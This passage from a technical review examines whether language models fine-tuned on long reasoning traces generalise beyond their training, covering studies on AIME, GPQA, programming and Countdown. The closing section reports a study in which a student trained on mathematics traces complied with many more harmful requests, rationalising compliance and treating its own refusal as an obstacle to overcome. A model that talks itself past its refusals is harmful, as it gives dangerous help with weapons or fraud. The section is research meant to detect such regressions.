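The Llama results are the hardest to explain by elicitation. Small training sets did little for Llama students, but 100,000 OpenThoughts examples greatly improved a Llama student's score on the 2025 AIME, which was held after the model's release. Because the student needed so many examples, it seems more likely that it learned to solve such problems than that training elicited an existing ability. However, only a pass@k test of the model before fine-tuning could show how rarely it already solved them.

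The random-digit result most needs repeating, because it depends on one student and on tests that the student's model family had partly memorised. Repeating it with an exam newer than the student would show whether the student can learn to calculate from traces full of false arithmetic.

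## Whether the gains carry over to new problems and other fields

Students that improve on exams written after they were trained have learned more than stored answers. Researchers disagree about how far the improvement extends, partly because they use "generalisation" to mean several things. It can mean solving new problems of the kind the student trained on, solving harder problems than it could before, coping with a changed rule in a familiar task, or improving in a field its traces never cover, such as programming after training on mathematics. Some studies also require that the student keep its old abilities, such as following instructions. A student can easily succeed at only some of these.

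### A changed rule and seven unfamiliar tests

Chu, Zhai and colleagues started the dispute in January 2025 with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which tested models on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24 works under the old rule, but the new rule requires a different solution, such as (13 − 1) × 6 / 3 = 24. In the second task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right".

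The team first fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model lightly, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Under the new card rule, more fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 11.5% to 3.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In the navigation task, the share of correct moves fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with more fine-tuning and rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning.

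The students fine-tuned on the card game were not trained on reasoning traces. Their training responses listed the cards and their values and then gave a correct formula, so a student could do well by always treating a king as 10. The team also tried examples that included failed attempts and a checker's messages, but the results were no better. Those attempts were in the prompt, and the student still had to write only the final response. Reinforcement learning let the model revise its answer after feedback. When the team allowed only one attempt, the model gained 0.5 points under the new rule, compared with 6.0 points when they allowed ten. Much of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore have come from practice at revising. Yu and colleagues cite several later studies in which students trained without traces generalised poorly.

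Ye and colleagues present their LIMO results as a direct challenge to the idea that fine-tuning leads to memorisation. They tested their first student, trained on 817 examples, on ten benchmarks and classed seven as outside its training domain.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 45.3 | 66.8 |
| Chinese high-school league | 27.3 | 75.4 |
| Chinese college entrance exam | 72.1 | 81.0 |
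| Chinese graduate entrance exams | 48.2 | 73.4 |
| Elementary mathematics, in Chinese | 56.7 | 76.2 |
| Minerva (undergraduate science and mathematics) | 41.2 | 44.9 |
| GPQA | 48.0 | 66.7 |

The average over these seven tests rises from 48.4% to 69.2%. Over all ten tests, the gain from the starting model is 22.9 points. The paper's abstract reports 40.5 points because it compares against a student that got worse after training on short NuminaMath solutions.

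Five of the seven tests are in mathematics, although four of those are in Chinese and the training set contained no Chinese problems. Only Minerva and GPQA go beyond mathematics, and the gain on Minerva is small. The apparent 19-point gain on GPQA may be too high, since *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from other teams that give a gain of 9 points.

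These results don't contradict those of Chu and colleagues. The card-playing models trained without traces and were tested on a rule that conflicted with every example they had trained on. LIMO's student model trained on long traces and was then tested on new questions under the usual rules of mathematics.

### Harder problems

Sun and colleagues looked at which problems become solvable as the training set grows. They sorted the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME into four tiers, based on the scores of six models. The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, usually solves the four easy problems. Students trained on about 1,000 traces usually solve the ten medium ones. The hard tier has twelve problems, and the top tier has four that hardly any model solves.

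The team then trained new students on different numbers of R1's traces. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts in each tier, with eight attempts per problem. The row for 1,000 traces averages four training runs, and the last two rows show public models.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
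| 100 traces | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 500 traces | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 traces | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 5,000 traces | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| 20,000 traces | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
| OpenThinker2-32B (about 1 million) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 | 78.8 |

A thousand traces are enough for a student to solve nearly all the medium problems. This is partly true by definition, because the team used the scores of LIMO and another student trained on 1,000 traces to set the boundary of the medium category. But the new students trained on different traces, and the team found the same pattern on the 2025 AIME.

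The topic of the traces had a surprisingly small effect on scores. The team trained each student on 1,000 traces from a single branch of mathematics, and average scores on the whole exam ranged from 51.0% for calculus to 58.6% for geometry. Choosing the 1,000 training problems most similar to the exam's medium and hard ones gave 56.0%, no real improvement on a mixed set. Choosing the least similar problems gave 49.6%, a drop of 6 points, which is well above the variation between training runs.

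In the hard tier, students often know what to do and slip somewhere along the way. If a solution has n steps and the student gets step i right with probability sᵢ, and the steps are independent, its chance of solving the problem is

P = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

A student that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will solve the problem 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will solve it 82% of the time. Sun and colleagues checked this on a geometry problem divided into four parts. LIMO's student got the parts right in 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of attempts, which multiply to 19%, and it solved the whole problem in one attempt out of eight. More training examples can plausibly make each step more reliable, which would explain why the hard tier keeps improving long after the medium tier has levelled off. Students trained on larger sets also got more weight updates, from about 16 for 100 traces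 to about 3,100 for 20,000, so some of the improvement may come from the extra updates rather than the new examples.

The students almost never solved the top four problems, however many traces they trained on. One is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The simplest method is to count cases by the number of blue corners, but R1 kept trying a more complicated formula based on the possible rotations, and its students tend to follow its strategies. R1 was right in only three of 32 attempts at these four problems, so its traces were poor training material for them. STILL-3, a model that can run Python code as it reasons, was right in eight.

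Later models can probably solve at least some of the four hardest problems. The 26 easier problems are worth 86.7% of the exam, so any model that averages more than that must sometimes solve one of the other four, and the best models of 2026 get nearly every AIME problem right. The zeros in the table therefore apply to 32-billion-parameter students of R1, not to language models in general.

### From mathematics to programming and science

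In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results on transfer between fields. They compared more than 20 public reasoning models with the models they were built from. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually improved on other tasks as well as mathematics, while fine-tuned ones often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

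Public models differ in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, one by imitating correct traces from Qwen3-32B and the other by reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
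| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Imitation helped with science and planning but hurt programming and instruction following. When asked for a resignation email, the student model trained by imitation wrote "Hmm" and "Wait" as if it were solving a competition problem.

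Some of the losses are probably failures to answer in the required form. HaluEval asks for a yes or a no, so guessing would score about 50%, and a student could hardly score 2.3% unless most of its answers were unusable. The team's summary measure is also unreliable. Their "transferability index" is the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics:

index = 100 × (gain elsewhere) / (gain in mathematics)

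A student trained on short solutions got an index of 741 for reasoning tasks outside mathematics, mainly because it had improved very little in mathematics. The scores on individual tests are easier to interpret.

Ren and colleagues suspected that training had stopped too early. They trained the same base model for eight passes over 20,480 correct mathematics traces, also from Qwen3-32B. They repeated the run with three random seeds and tested the student at several points during training.

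| Weight updates | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 40.3 | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 |

Performance outside mathematics fell sharply within 20 updates, then recovered and passed its starting level. The three runs rarely differed by more than a few points, so the pattern isn't an accident of one run. A researcher who stopped after one pass would see a large gain in mathematics, small gains in science and programming, and a loss in instruction following. With a lower learning rate, one pass left the student at 34.4% on LiveCodeBench and 40.5% on instruction following, a pattern of losses similar to the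 one Huan and colleagues found. Too little training is therefore a good explanation of their result, though Ren and colleagues did not test it directly by continuing training on Huan and colleagues' data.

The early collapse occurs largely because the student doesn't finish its responses within the limit of 32,768 tokens. After 20 updates, its responses to the instruction-following test averaged 28,300 tokens, up from 3,700 before training. On GPQA, the average rose from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 and then fell to 9,000. But learning to finish can't explain why the student ended up 22 points above its starting score on GPQA, since the untrained model's answers were already well under the limit.

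Two responses to the same geometry problem show the change. After 40 updates, the student derived an equation it could not solve, repeatedly wrote that it was stuck, and ran out of space. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error, solved the problem a second way, found that the two results disagreed, and traced the disagreement to the error.

The comparison with reinforcement learning also gave a different result. With the same base model, problems and number of updates, Ren and colleagues' best version of reinforcement learning scored 19.7% on the AIME and 44.0% on LiveCodeBench, well below imitation. Huan and colleagues' version had scored 55.7% on the AIME. Such different results from the same base model show that much depends on how each team set up the training, and neither study can settle which method generalises better.

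### What a number game teaches

If student models learn a way of working from long traces, the subject of the traces should matter less than the method they show. Ren and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 traces of the number game Countdown, which contain plenty of trial, checking and backtracking but hardly any mathematics beyond basic arithmetic.

The team compared the Countdown student with students trained on four other datasets, each with a similar number of examples. Three used the same mathematics problems, paired with the teacher's full traces, with only the final write-ups, or with short human solutions from NuminaMath. The fourth consisted of programming traces from QwQ-32B.

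| Training examples | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 41.8 | 37.5 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 |
| Mathematics, write-ups only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| Countdown traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 |
| Mathematics traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| Programming traces | 95.7 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 66.9 |

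The untrained model's GPQA score is 44.1% in one of the team's tables and 41.8% in the others, a difference too small to affect the comparison.

The Countdown student gained 27 points on the AIME without training on any competition problems. The student trained on write-ups saw correct solutions to 20,000 relevant problems but gained only 2.3 points. Training on the working, even without relevant mathematics, therefore helped much more than training on relevant mathematics without the working. The gap between these two students on MATH-500 is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. These results are some of the strongest evidence that students learn a procedure they can use elsewhere. The programming traces also support this, since training on them raised the AIME score by nearly 46 points.

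The subject of the traces still matters. Training on mathematics traces raised the AIME score 24 points more than training on Countdown traces did, and programming traces gave the best programming score by 12 points. Countdown traces improved the LiveCodeBench score only about a third as much as mathematics traces did, and they lowered the instruction-following score by 3 points.

The student's existing knowledge also matters. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started out much weaker at mathematics. Countdown traces raised its MATH-500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%, while mathematics traces raised it to 80.3%. A procedure for searching and checking is of little use to a model that lacks the mathematical knowledge to come up with approaches to try. This fits the idea that the Countdown traces got Qwen to use mathematics it had already learned, but it leaves open whether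 the procedure was new to Qwen or also learned in pretraining.

Countdown is nearly the same game as the one Chu and colleagues used. Their student learned from formulas alone and did worse when the value of a king changed, whereas Qwen learned from long traces and improved at geometry and programming. The models and tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that the lack of traces was a major reason the earlier student failed.

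### Scientific argument

Science and programming questions resemble mathematics in having answers that a program can check, but judging an argument is a different kind of task. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) tests language models on seven tasks based on research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals. In one, the model reads a reviewer's comment and a sentence from the paper's authors, and must decide whether the authors are conceding the point, disputing it or merely being polite. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model of 2025, was right 49.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.5%, about the same as guessing among three options, and an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 40.0%.

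The team concludes that strong general reasoning does not transfer to scientific argument. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it doesn't compare o3's performance before and after its reasoning training. O3 may have improved a lot and still performed poorly. It also did well on other tasks, with 96% accuracy at picking out testable claims. The models are now more than a year old.

The training experiment is more informative. The team fine-tuned small Llama models on 3,000 examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Each example included an explanation of two to four sentences, which Gemini had written after seeing the correct answer. After this training, the 3-billion-parameter student beat o3 at judging the authors' replies. For a task like this, a few thousand examples from the relevant field may help more than a general improvement in reasoning, although the team did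 not compare them with mathematics traces.

### Students that copy the length

Ren and colleagues' results depend heavily on the strength of the student. They trained four Qwen3 base models on the same mathematics traces. The 14-billion-parameter model gained most, the 8- and 4-billion-parameter models gained less, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model hardly gained at all. After eight passes, the smallest model's score had fallen from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500, from 5.7% to 5.0% on AIME and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA. Its only clear improvement in reasoning was on MMLU-Pro, from 22.0% to 33.7%.

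However, the small student had learned to write at length. Its AIME responses grew from 7,100 tokens to 29,900, so most probably hit the limit. On one number-theory problem, it found the right candidates early and then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times without finishing the check. Shorter traces might have suited it better, since the same base model learned more from short traces than from long ones in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*.

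To see what the small student had missed, the team compared the probabilities that it and the 14-billion-parameter student gave to the tokens in 11 long training traces. The larger student's biggest advantages were often on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The small student could follow much of the local calculation but was worse at predicting when the teacher would draw a conclusion or change course. The larger student also did better on mathematical words such as "digits" and "sqrt", so the difference was not limited to these transitions.

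Poor training examples can prevent transfer even in a strong student. The human solutions in the table above are short and often skip steps. Training on them nearly halved Qwen3-14B's LiveCodeBench score and lowered its instruction-following score from 64.2% to 52.8%, with little or no recovery over the eight passes. Qwen3-32B's write-ups of the same problems, also without long traces, improved both scores. Anyone who tested fine-tuning only with the human solutions would wrongly conclude that it doesn't generalise.

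### Weaker refusals

The habits that a student learns from mathematics traces can carry over to other tasks in harmful ways. Ren and colleagues gave their students 300 harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons, fraud and invasion of privacy, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each response fully complied. Qwen3-14B complied with 20.0% of the requests before training, 53.7% after training on mathematics traces, and 23.3% after training on the write-ups alone. The two trained students had learned from the same harmless problems, and their compliance rates differ by about eight standard errors.

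The untrained model often refused in a sentence or two. The student trained on traces would start with a warning, then justify answering, for instance by claiming that the request was "for educational purposes". A phrase-matching program found this kind of self-justification in 67.3% of that student's responses, compared with 31.0% after training on write-ups and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that long traces teach a student to keep going until it gets past each obstacle, and that it then treats its own refusal as another obstacle.

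The working in the traces seems to be responsible for the drop in refusals, rather than a general improvement in giving full answers. The student trained on write-ups got higher ratings for its answers to ordinary requests but still refused nearly as often as before. However, a phrase count can't show what happens inside the model. A developer who trains a model on long mathematics traces should test its refusals afterwards, even if the training data contains nothing harmful.
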